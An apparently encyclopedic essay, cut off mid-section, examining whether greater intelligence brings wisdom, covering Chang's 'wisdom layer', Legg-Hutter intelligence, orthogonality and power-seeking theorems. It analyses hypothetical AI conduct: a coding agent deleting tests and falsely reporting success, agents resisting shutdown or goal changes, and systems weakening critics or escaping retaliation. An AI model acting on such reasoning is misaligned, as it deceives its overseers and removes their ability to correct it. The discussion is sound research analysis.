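# Does intelligence alone yield wisdom? The intelligence-completeness thesis and rival approaches to AI design

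## The claim that enough intelligence brings wisdom

The intelligence-completeness thesis is the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system is thereby wise. On this view, a capable enough system would look far ahead, consider everyone its actions affect and avoid irreversible losses, without its designers having to build any of that in. If the thesis is true, developers who make an artificial intelligence (AI) system more capable also make it wiser, and research aimed specifically at wisdom is mostly wasted. If it is false, they could end up with a system that is extremely good at reaching its goals but has no tendency to notice when one of them is harmful.

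In *Architectural Wisdom*, a position paper from Stanford University published in June 2026, Edward Y. Chang coined the name "intelligence-completeness thesis" for a view he rejects. He wants to add a "wisdom layer" to AI systems, a component that checks and reshapes an objective before the rest of the system optimises it, and he treats the thesis as the strongest objection to that proposal. As he states the objection, a truly intelligent agent plans further ahead, considers affected parties and avoids irreversible loss because all of these matter to achieving any goal. A wisdom layer would then be more of the same intelligence, gained through more computing power and better data, and would not need a separate name. Chang grants that smarter systems do, on average, handle long horizons and affected parties better than less smart ones, but he cites no measurements for this.

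The dispute is older than the name. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways greater intelligence might improve a machine's moral behaviour: the machine might find good behaviour useful, keep a benevolent disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. They judged these routes either insufficient or unlikely to work in a highly intelligent system unless its designers deliberately prepared for them.

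### What counts as wisdom

Wisdom here means considering long-run effects, affected parties and irreversible losses, and asking whether a goal should be pursued at all. This definition follows Chang, who requires a system to state three assumptions before it acts: how far into the future it counts consequences, for whom it counts them, and which losses cannot be repaired. He also requires these assumptions to be "nondegenerate", meaning that the system may not silently set any of them to zero. He makes no claim about virtue, consciousness or knowledge of moral truth.

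Psychologists usually include more in their definitions of wisdom. *The Intelligent Attitude*, a paper on what intelligence tests leave out, describes a "balance theory" in which wise people, guided by positive ethical values, seek a common good by balancing their own interests, other people's and larger ones over both the short and long term. This clearly overlaps with Chang on time and other people, but the ethical values have no counterpart in the working sense, since Chang leaves contested values to human institutions. The same paper reports a model in which concern for others, an exploratory outlook and control of one's emotions affect how far knowledge and self-reflection lead to wise behaviour. If anything like that held for machines, it would count against the thesis, because part of what makes behaviour wise would not be a cognitive ability. But the model describes people in challenging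 everyday situations, and applying it to machines would be a large extrapolation.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. Chang gives the example of a patient with persistent back pain. Suppose the patient wants a healthy back for its own sake, so that health is the final goal and a visit to the doctor is an instrumental one. Pain is easier to observe than the state of the spine, so the patient may come to use it as a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they want. "Make the pain stop" is then a misspecified objective, a stated goal that omits or distorts part of what the person who sets it wants. A painkiller satisfies it completely, but the patient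 resumes normal activity and the damage builds up unnoticed until it is past repair. The fault lay in the task the patient set, since the treatment was, as Chang points out, highly effective at it.

### Instrumental and general intelligence

Whether the thesis is true depends heavily on what "intelligence" means. In much of AI research it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve given goals, whatever they are. The best-known formal version comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who distilled many informal definitions into an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then wrote that down as an equation:

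$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The left-hand side is the agent's intelligence, a single number. The symbols on the right have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that answers the agent's actions with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The set $E$ contains every environment that has a computable description and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
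- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the value that the agent obtains in $\mu$, meaning the sum of all the rewards it can expect to collect there.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. Each additional bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

To score well, an agent must do well in many environments. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, earns high reward in the chess environment and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward.

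Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because $K$ is not computable. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) lists two further problems: the result depends on the choice of reference computer, and performance in environments of complexity 100 or less almost completely determines the score, although almost all environments are more complex. These problems are reasons to distrust any particular score, but they make little difference to the question about wisdom, which depends on where the reward comes from.

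Legg and Hutter place the reward signal in the environment, outside the agent, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. They acknowledge that this is artificial, since the universe does not provide rewards and human pains and pleasures are internal. But they argue that an agent with complete control over its own reward would make the framework meaningless, because it could give itself the maximum forever. A more accurate scheme would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and issues rewards, and they treat this system as part of the environment for convenience. In either case, the agent has no say in what earns reward. An agent that gave up reward because it judged the goal a bad one would therefore score lower.

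Legg and Hutter treat time similarly. They first consider discounting, which shrinks a reward by a fixed factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, an agent will not plan further than about 20 steps ahead. They reject any fixed factor because, for every horizon, some task needs a longer one. Instead, they cap the total reward in each environment. The environment then defines both the goal and the trade-off between sooner and later rewards. A very high-scoring agent looks as far ahead as the rewards extend and has no reason to look further, and it considers other people to the extent that the reward depends on them.

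Philosophers who write about advanced AI often use "intelligence" in much the same way. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives it a deliberately narrow meaning, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a future Tuesday, and who therefore prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit calls this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, and asks readers to agree only that the man need not be unintelligent, since he may still plan superbly around his preference.

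General intelligence is the whole range of human-like cognitive ability, including reflection on goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, contrast it with instrumental intelligence by comparing a foot soldier with an army general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle in order to win the war. They suspect that the two notions are ends of a continuum, with systems in between that can widen their view of a problem to some degree. Häggström doubts that there are two notions, because he cannot think of an aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, and winning the war is also a goal.

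The thesis is false under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, as Chang's example of social media shows. Suppose the reward is the time users spend on a platform. If outrage holds attention, a good optimiser will learn to supply it, and the reward doesn't account for users' health ten years later or for people outside the platform whom misinformation harms. A better optimiser will score higher and can still be as unwise as the reward allows.

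Other definitions of intelligence also make the thesis true. Sternberg (2019), in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, argues that a definition of intelligence as adaptation to the environment would have to consider whether behaviour helps to perpetuate the human and other species, or is indifferent or destructive to that end. *Criterion-Referenced Assessment of Intelligence as Adaptation to the Environment* describes the same concept as intelligence used for a broad common good, and contrasts it with conventional intelligence, which people have often used for short-term gains that led to long-term losses such as climate change and pollution. A clever but ruinous plan is not adaptively intelligent, so a system with enough adaptive intelligence is wise more or less by definition. Chang could accept this definition and still build his wisdom layer, but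 he would have to call it part of intelligence.

So the disagreement worth having is about systems between these two extremes. Their abilities are at least as broad as a human's and include the ability to think about goals, but the definition does not determine how they will use that ability.

### Three arguments and two strengths

People argue for the thesis in at least three ways. The literature has no settled names for these arguments, so the labels here are this reference's own. Another of Chang's cases helps to tell them apart. A developer asks a coding agent, a program that edits software, to clean up a repository, the store of a project's files. The agent deletes the tests that show whether the code works, rewrites the documentation, removes inconvenient files and reports success. Each argument gives a different reason to think a more intelligent agent would have left the tests alone.

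According to the instrumental argument, foresight and regard for others serve any goal, so a capable optimiser will have them. The agent would keep the tests because a repository that breaks next week is a worse result even by the standard of tidiness. Chang's statement of the thesis is a version of this argument, and Legg and Hutter have a toy case that supports the part about foresight. An agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest and get a small reward now, or climb and get nothing until the slide down, when the reward is much larger. An agent that plans only one step ahead stays at the bottom, while one that plans two steps ahead climbs and collects more.

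According to the reflection argument, an intelligent agent would examine its final goals and drop bad ones. In this case, it would conclude that a tidy repository is not worth having if tidying breaks it. Müller and Cannon note that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them for ethical or other reasons, and act accordingly. They expect that a system far exceeding human cognitive performance could do the same.

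The understanding argument, perhaps the most natural of the three, holds that an intelligent system would work out what its designers meant and do that. Any competent programmer, for example, knows that "clean up" does not mean "delete the tests". Müller and Cannon mention a related puzzle, the "singularity paradox", in which people fear machines that are supposed to be superintelligent yet too dumb to have common sense.

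Only the reflection argument needs the agent's final goal to change. The instrumental argument is supposed to work for an agent with any final goal. The understanding argument depends on which goal the agent thought the instruction expressed.

The thesis also has a stronger and a weaker version, which call for different evidence. The stronger version, the necessity claim, is that intelligence must bring wisdom. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a forum post, states this unusually frankly, asserting that superintelligence will necessarily become beneficial. Its argument is that any system able to improve itself repeatedly must recognise patterns across logic, aesthetics and ethics together, and cannot keep goals that conflict with what it recognises. One coherent description of an intelligent but unwise system is enough to refute the necessity claim. The weaker version, the tendency claim, is only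 that intelligence usually brings wisdom in AI systems as developers build them. Chang's concession about smarter systems is a mild form of it. A single unwise system, real or imagined, does not refute the tendency claim; that requires comparing how often weaker and stronger systems fail when given the same flawed objective.

### Chang's four replies

Chang answers the thesis with two main arguments and two supporting observations:

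1. An intelligent system optimises within the goal it has, and more optimising power does not by itself give it the authority to ask whether that goal deserves to be optimised.
2. By Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, a superintelligent system with a terrible goal is a coherent possibility.
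3. Intelligence and wisdom turn up separately, since the painkiller and the coding agent are effective and unwise, while Odysseus, tied to the mast before he hears the Sirens, is safe without any further deliberation.
4. Language models are far more capable than they were three years ago, and yet sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests), invented facts, misleading accounts of their own reasoning and concerns about unsafe use of tools all persist.

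These replies do not all address the same position. The point about goal-taking nearly follows from the instrumental definition, and someone who means general intelligence by "intelligence" will deny that an intelligent system must take its goal as given. Orthogonality bears on the necessity claim. Bostrom limits it to what is logically possible and adds that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. It therefore gives little indication of how often capable systems will turn out unwise.

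Chang's examples of intelligence and wisdom separating are illustrations he selected, and he describes the coding agent as stylised. The Odysseus story is doubtful evidence for the separation. Odysseus needed considerable intelligence to foresee what the song would do to him and to arrange the ropes beforehand, so a defender of the thesis could cite the story too.

The persistence of failures is the last of the four replies and the only one that addresses the tendency claim. Chang concedes here that the boundary is blurred, because a system that learns from records of human deliberation may pick up habits of reasoning that look wise, though he doubts that they would hold up under adversarial pressure. He also admits that wisdom has no benchmarks like those for intelligence. He observes that greater scale has not eliminated the failures, but they may still have become much rarer, and he gives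 no rates.

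## Whether a better optimiser looks further ahead and counts more people

The instrumental argument can rely only on what helps an agent to succeed, whatever its goal. It has three premises:

1. For almost any goal, success depends partly on distant effects, on how other people react and on which options remain open.
2. A capable optimiser foresees these things.
3. An optimiser acts on whatever it foresees that bears on its success.

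It follows that a capable optimiser takes the future, other people and lost options into account, and nobody has to build that in.

The claim about success is hard to deny. Suppose a manufacturer has an AI system buy its parts, and the system's only goal is low cost. It could save money this quarter by pushing a small supplier's prices so low that the supplier goes bankrupt. But next year there may be nobody left who makes the part, and other suppliers who saw what happened may ask for payment in advance. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, makes a similar point with Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity. Once someone has imposed an end on an artefact, and the artefact has to pursue it over a long period, certain enabling conditions become necessary. In the parts example, one such condition is that suppliers stay in business.

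There are also good reasons to expect a capable agent to have foresight. Bostrom argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the true instrumental reasons for its actions. It also has a reason to look for them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) explains that free information never leaves an agent with fewer possibilities, because the agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway.

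The last premise is close to a definition of an optimiser, but under it, as under Legg and Hutter's measure, the future and other people count only insofar as they affect the goal. Whether that amounts to wisdom depends on how much of the future and how many people affect the goal.

### A recommender with two feeds

Chang's social media example involves two faults, a short horizon and the neglect of non-users. A toy version with made-up numbers shows which of them greater capability would fix.

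A recommender has to choose one of two feeds for a user and stick with it. The outrage feed earns a reward of 10 a day for 100 days, after which the user quits and the reward stops. The balanced feed earns 6 a day for ever. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives $t$ days from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The two feeds are then worth

$$V_{\text{outrage}} = \frac{10\,(1-\gamma^{100})}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{6}{1-\gamma}.$$

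The outrage feed wins exactly when $10\,(1-\gamma^{100}) > 6$, or $\gamma^{100} < 0.4$, which means the discount factor $\gamma$ is below about 0.991.

Discount factors are easier to think about as lengths of time. The daily weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is called the effective horizon. A steady reward that lasts for ever is worth as much as the same reward at full weight for that many days. Legg and Hutter's factor of 0.95 therefore corresponds to about 20 steps. Days beyond the effective horizon still count. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the horizon is 100 days, but the days after the hundredth carry about 37% of the total weight. At $\gamma = 0.995$ the horizon is 200 days and the days after the hundredth carry about 61%, so losing them outweighs the gain from the extra 4 a day.

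| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Outrage feed | Outrage feed if the user never quit | Balanced feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 days | 634 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 0.995 | 200 days | 788 | 2,000 | 1,200 |

A perfect optimiser picks the outrage feed when the discount factor is 0.99 and rejects it at 0.995. The choice at 0.99 is not a mistake, since the optimiser correctly predicts that the user will quit on day 100 and correctly calculates that 634 is more than 600. More computing power wouldn't change the choice, because the discount factor is part of what the recommender maximises.

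Greater capability does correct some bad choices, though. Suppose a weak optimiser with a discount factor of 0.995 fails to foresee the quitting. It values the outrage feed at 2,000 and picks it, but ends up with 788. With a better model of its users, it would switch to the balanced feed once it estimated the probability of quitting at more than about 66%. The user would then get a better feed even though the objective was the same. Defenders of the thesis have this kind of case in mind, and it is probably common, since many bad plans also serve the planner's own objective poorly.

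Better forecasts can also hurt the user, because some of the mistakes they correct were protecting the user. Suppose a weak optimiser at 0.99 wrongly predicts that the outrage feed will drive people away after 50 days. It then values that feed at only 395 and chooses the balanced one. Correcting the forecast to 100 days makes it switch to outrage. A more capable optimiser at 0.995 could also hurt the user by discovering a version of the outrage feed that keeps people for 183 days, just long enough to make outrage the higher-valued choice again.

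### Harm to people who can't retaliate

To look at non-users separately, suppose that people who get the outrage feed never quit, so it beats the balanced feed by 4 a day at every discount factor. Suppose also that it spreads misinformation that harms people who have never opened the app. The reward doesn't include this harm, so it can change the recommender's choice only if those people can use lawsuits, advertisers or regulators to reduce the outrage feed's reward by more than 4 a day. The choice therefore depends on how much they can reduce the reward, however severe the harm.

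So an optimiser can count other people in the sense of predicting what they will do, yet give no weight to what happens to them. The difference matters more as the optimiser gets more capable, because it can then reduce the cost those people impose as well as predict it. Suppose the non-users can impose a cost of 5 a day. A recommender that can do nothing about this nets 5 from outrage and chooses the balanced feed. A more capable one might cut the cost to 2 by spending 1 a day on lobbying and burying complaints. It would then net 7 from outrage and go back to it, so the less capable system behaves better here. In general, the optimiser gains by weakening the people it harms whenever the remaining cost plus the expense of weakening them is less than 4 a day.

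An agent that keeps its own options open may also have a strong reason to close other people's. In the original example, the recommender with a discount factor of 0.995 chooses the balanced feed only because the user can leave. If it could lock the user in, perhaps by buying up the rival platforms, the outrage feed would be worth 2,000 instead of 788. Since the balanced feed is worth 1,200, the recommender would give up as much as 800 in value to remove the user's ability to leave. Wisdom in the working sense includes concern for irreversible losses, whoever suffers them, but the instrumental argument gives no general reason to avoid losses to others.

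### From prudence to power-seeking

Other writers have used similar reasoning to reach a far less comforting conclusion. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to model their own operation and to improve themselves. If so, a system with a harmless goal could still cause harm.

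Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis: some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five:

- **Self-preservation.** An agent that is still around can usually do more for its goal.
- **Goal-content integrity.** An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later.
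- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning and more information tend to improve decisions.
- **Better technology.** It turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- **Resources.** Matter, energy and computing power serve almost any project.

A modest goal does not necessarily remove the incentive to acquire resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Each check is less useful than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if acquiring more resources doesn't sacrifice anything it cares about.

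Goal-content integrity gives the recommender at 0.99 a reason not to lengthen its horizon, even if it is intelligent enough to detect that the horizon is short. With a longer horizon it would choose the balanced feed, which scores 600 by its present standard instead of 634.

Bostrom warns against relying on instrumental values to keep a superintelligent system's conduct safe. He allows that designers might arrange things so that an agent whose goal is to calculate the decimals of pi could best do so by promoting human welfare. But if the agent later expected to calculate more decimals by destroying humanity than by cooperating, it would change its behaviour at once, even though its intelligence and goal had stayed the same.

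Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of this on a mathematical footing. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function $R$ assigns a reward to each state. They define the power of a state $s$ as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V_R^{*}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

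Here $V_R^{*}(s,\gamma)$ is the largest discounted total the agent can collect starting from $s$ under the reward function $R$. Turner and colleagues subtract $R(s)$, the reward for the present state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over reward functions. Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down can only stay shut down, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can rest in either of two states will choose the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

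The central results concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions. Suppose an agent cares only about its average reward in the very long run and can end up shut down, in corner A or in corner B. Any three different rewards, say 3, 1 and 0, can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them. In the other four, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. With a thousand corners, it would avoid shutdown in all but about one case in a thousand. The general proof also swaps rewards between states. It shows that every reward function that favours the side with fewer options can be rearranged into one that favours the side with more.

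One example in the paper seems to support the instrumental argument. A robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to break the vase straight away, because doing so would leave it with strictly fewer options. Optimisation alone therefore produces a kind of care about irreversible loss. But Turner and colleagues also show that agents maximising long-run average reward tend to avoid being shut down, again because staying on leaves them more options. The robot spares the vase to keep its own options open, and nothing in the result protects a vase that matters only to its owner.

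Looking further ahead makes this worse in one respect. When $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, and if rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, a path with more options is no more likely to be optimal than one with fewer. The shutdown result is for $\gamma = 1$. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. If that is right, developers who lengthen a recommender's horizon to stop it burning out its users also move it towards the conditions in which control is most useful to it.

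The conjecture is unproved, and the theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments. Turner and colleagues point out that even superhuman learned behaviour is rarely optimal. A chapter of a later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour. Turner and colleagues also say that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents disempower others. They cite earlier experiments in which an agent shared a game with a human player. Agents that minimised the human's influence over the game behaved like adversaries, and agents that maximised it were helpful, which suggests that a lot depends on the objective.

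### How strong the default is

Several philosophers think that these arguments overstate how likely power-seeking is. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts that power, technology and resources would probably be useful to a superintelligent agent, but argues that pursuing them may still be irrational, because the pursuit requires sacrifices and may fail. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and develop advanced technology first.

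To test the claim about pursuit, Gallow supposes that the agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether it would choose a given act more often than chance. He finds that the agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more choices later. He finds no better than even odds that it will promote its own survival, enhance its own cognition or acquire resources. The biases can also conflict. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow noted that more plans begin by seeking power, which makes the agent more likely to seek it, but that these plans also leave more to chance, which makes it less likely to. He had no idea which effect would be stronger in the case under discussion.

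Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an argument for catastrophe has to show that AI agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Many agents might pursue power without going that far, just as most people who want money don't rob banks, because they also care about fairness and other people's welfare. He thinks that the theorems of Turner and colleagues fall well short of showing this. His best example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in for ever but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either agents really would go, which would give us an easy way to make them harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike. In the second case,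 counting states is also a poor way to predict whether an agent would accept shutdown.

Thorstad also objects to swapping rewards, because an agent maximises the values it has, and facts about rearranged versions of those values do not directly predict what it will do. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so real ones are not arbitrary, but they suspect that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. The theorems do not settle this, because they show that an incentive exists across most rearrangements, and how often developers will produce such an incentive is an empirical question.

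Tarsney defends a weaker version of convergence. He imagines an agent facing a tree of choices and chance events, and measures its power by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) available to it. If one branch offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, an agent with randomly generated goals is strictly more likely to choose the larger branch. If the larger branch extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to reach it.

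Most real choices, however, close some possibilities and open others, and then the ranking often fails. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first branch lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 3 in 12, leaving 1 in 12 for each of the rest. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster prefers the first branch, where it can rule the disaster out, because the second leaves a 1 in 12 chance of it. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second branch, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. Nobody can say which branch offers more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, without knowing something about the agent's goals.

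Tarsney's main exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such a chance would tempt most agents of the kind he models, unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt had serious downsides. In a world with many powerful parties, convergence may be of relatively little use for prediction.

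Gallow agrees with Bostrom that an agent will be biased towards preserving its desires, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts are inadequate.

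These criticisms are also a problem for the intelligence-completeness thesis, because the instrumental argument relies on the same inference from "useful for almost any goal" to "a capable agent will do it". If Gallow is right that usefulness doesn't settle what is worth pursuing, then good relations with other people may be useful to most agents and still not be worth what a particular agent would have to give up for them. If the inference is sound, it supports self-preservation and resource acquisition as well as foresight. Defenders of the thesis who expect capable agents to be prudent but not to seek power need some reason to think that one will occur without the other in practice.

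### Cooperation among near-equals

The best available reason is that power-seeking is often imprudent. An agent that deals repeatedly with others of similar strength usually does better by cooperating. Some critics and defenders of convergence make points that support this. Gallow observes that having more options than others can cause resentment and competition. Tarsney notes that pursuing power in a world of many powers is risky and closes off attractive alternatives. Bostrom himself accepts that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the convergent reasons in ways nobody fully understands.

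A small extension of the recommender example shows what the reply needs. Let an agent earn $C$ a day by cooperating. If it exploits its partner it earns $T$ a day, which is more than $C$, for the $d$ days it takes the partner to notice and respond. After that it earns $P$ a day for ever. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\gamma^{d} \;\ge\; \frac{T-C}{T-P}.$$

The recommender is a special case with $T = 10$, $C = 6$, $P = 0$ and $d = 100$, which again gives a threshold of 0.4. In effect, the outrage feed exploits someone for a hundred days who can only punish it by leaving.

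The inequality contains most of the conditions for cooperation. The agent has to be patient, and its partners have to notice quickly. If the user noticed after one day, a discount factor of 0.4 would be enough, but a delay of 100 days requires about 0.991. The partner's response also has to reduce the agent's reward enough. If a weaker partner could only reduce the daily reward to 5, cooperation would need an effective horizon of about 450 days, compared with about 110 if the partner could reduce it to zero. If the agent could still earn 6 or more a day after the partner's strongest response, no discounting agent would cooperate, however patient. Finally, the relationship has to be likely to continue, since any daily chance that it will end for other reasons works like extra discounting.

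The formula also assumes that partners can always retaliate. Suppose instead that the agent can try to put itself permanently beyond retaliation. It would gain 10 a day for ever if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, while cooperation would still yield 6 a day. The attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 60%, whatever the discount factor. A system with a 50% chance would go on cooperating, but if greater capability raised its chance to 70%, it would stop, however far ahead it looked.

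This is a serious difficulty for the thesis, which is about what happens as intelligence increases. The reply works while nobody is far ahead, and a large enough advantage in intelligence could end that. Even if many AI systems improve at a similar rate and keep one another in check, they could all be far ahead of human beings. People who could no longer penalise any of them would be in the position of the non-users, as future generations already are.

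Two considerations make the outlook less bleak. First, power need not come at other people's expense. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. In his sense, they all have absolute power over the order. He expects conflict only where agents want different things and won't defer. Second, Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's own options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. The strength of this argument depends on whether the agent has any use for interacting with people.

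Bostrom describes a more durable solution, in which an agent adopts keeping its commitments as a final goal and lets others verify that it has done so. The agent could have an instrumental reason to do this, because it may otherwise miss out on good deals with others who can't trust it. It would presumably go on keeping its promises even when it no longer needed the partners it made them to. But it would then be acting on the new final goal, since its original reasons for adopting that goal would no longer apply.

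## Whether an intelligent agent would question its own goals

An agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, something it pursues for its own sake, in order to get better deals. Its final goals have then changed, but only because it expected the change to serve its old goal. The reflection argument depends on a different case, in which an agent drops a final goal because it judges the goal bad, even though that goal will then be less likely to be achieved.

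Chang distinguishes goal-taking agents, which optimise within the goal they have, from goal-questioning agents, which ask whether that goal should be optimised at all. His example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI system whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns all available matter, including human beings, into paperclips. It predicts and plans superbly but never asks whether more paperclips are worth having. Chang thinks more optimising power would not change this, because the system is searching for ways to make paperclips rather than reasons to make them.

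Chang also gives a case of someone replacing a goal. Gilgamesh, the hero of the Mesopotamian epic, seeks immortality after his friend Enkidu dies. He fails and returns to the city of Uruk, where the wall still stands. In Chang's reading, Gilgamesh stops trying to preserve himself and instead tries to preserve what lets a community endure. Gilgamesh had no added component for correcting objectives, so a defender of the thesis could say that he arrived at the new goal with the same mind he had used to look for immortality.

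### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle made a similar distinction in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book VI, chapters 12 and 13). He defines cleverness as the ability to find and take the steps that lead to whatever goal a person has set. He considers it praiseworthy if the goal is noble and mere villainy if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom, in his account, requires both cleverness and a good goal, and the good goal comes from virtue of character. He argues that vice distorts a person's view of what is worth pursuing, so nobody can be practically wise without being good.

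The paperclip maximiser is clever in this sense but not wise, so Aristotle seems to agree with Chang that more cleverness will not produce a good aim. But he also holds that full virtue requires practical wisdom, so good aims and good reasoning about them have to develop together. That is hard to reconcile with a separate layer that supplies wisdom to a reasoner that has none.

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reason discovers facts and means, but a desire has to supply the end. He thought that preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger would not be contrary to reason. By that standard, the paperclip maximiser makes no mistake in its reasoning.

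Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, uses Hume's view to pose a dilemma for anyone who thinks an agent can learn better final goals. If an agent had a reason to change a final goal, the old goal must have failed to meet some background standard, and meeting that standard was the real final goal all along. If it had no reason, the change was arbitrary and the agent learned nothing. Petersen thinks there is a way out. All defenders of the reflection argument need one, and they differ mainly in the standard by which they think an agent could judge its goals.

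### What orthogonality rules out

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalises the paperclip case. It holds that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. "More or less" allows for exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for complex motivations, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. None of Bostrom's exceptions concerns ethics, so they don't support the intelligence-completeness thesis. "In principle" matters more, because it limits the orthogonality thesis to a claim about which agents are possible.

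Chang drops both qualifiers, writing that an arbitrarily intelligent system can have arbitrary final goals. He argues that if intelligence implied wisdom, orthogonality would be false. Since he takes orthogonality to be true, he concludes that intelligence does not imply wisdom.

This argument is valid, but it will not persuade an opponent who does not already accept orthogonality. Anyone who believes that intelligence brings wisdom rejects orthogonality, at least for the kind of intelligence they have in mind, and Chang gives them no separate reason to accept it. Bostrom defends orthogonality on the grounds that a search for good plans can serve any goal. That is persuasive on his instrumental definition of intelligence, but an opponent who means general intelligence can reply that his definition leaves out the part that matters.

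Bostrom has a good answer to this, though it isn't the one Chang uses. He says that a system could fall short of full rationality and still be very powerful. Even if some moral facts would move any fully rational agent, a system might plan impeccably but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. His argument also doesn't require Hume to be right that beliefs alone cannot motivate. If some beliefs can, a system could have other desires strong enough to override them, or might never form those beliefs. So the paperclip maximiser would be just as dangerous even if an opponent refused to call it intelligent.

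None of this affects the tendency claim, since possible systems may still be rare. Bostrom suggests predicting a system's final goals by asking what its designers want and whether they can engineer it. He adds that digital minds copied from human brains might inherit human motives. If designers mostly wanted considerate systems and knew how to build them, most capable systems would be considerate, and orthogonality would still be true. Bostrom is not optimistic about this, since he thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values.

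### A paperclip maximiser that reflects

Müller and Cannon developed the reflection argument to criticise the standard case that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. That case combines orthogonality with the claim that AI systems will exceed humans in virtually every domain and escape human control. Müller and Cannon object that such a system should also exceed humans at reflecting on goals.

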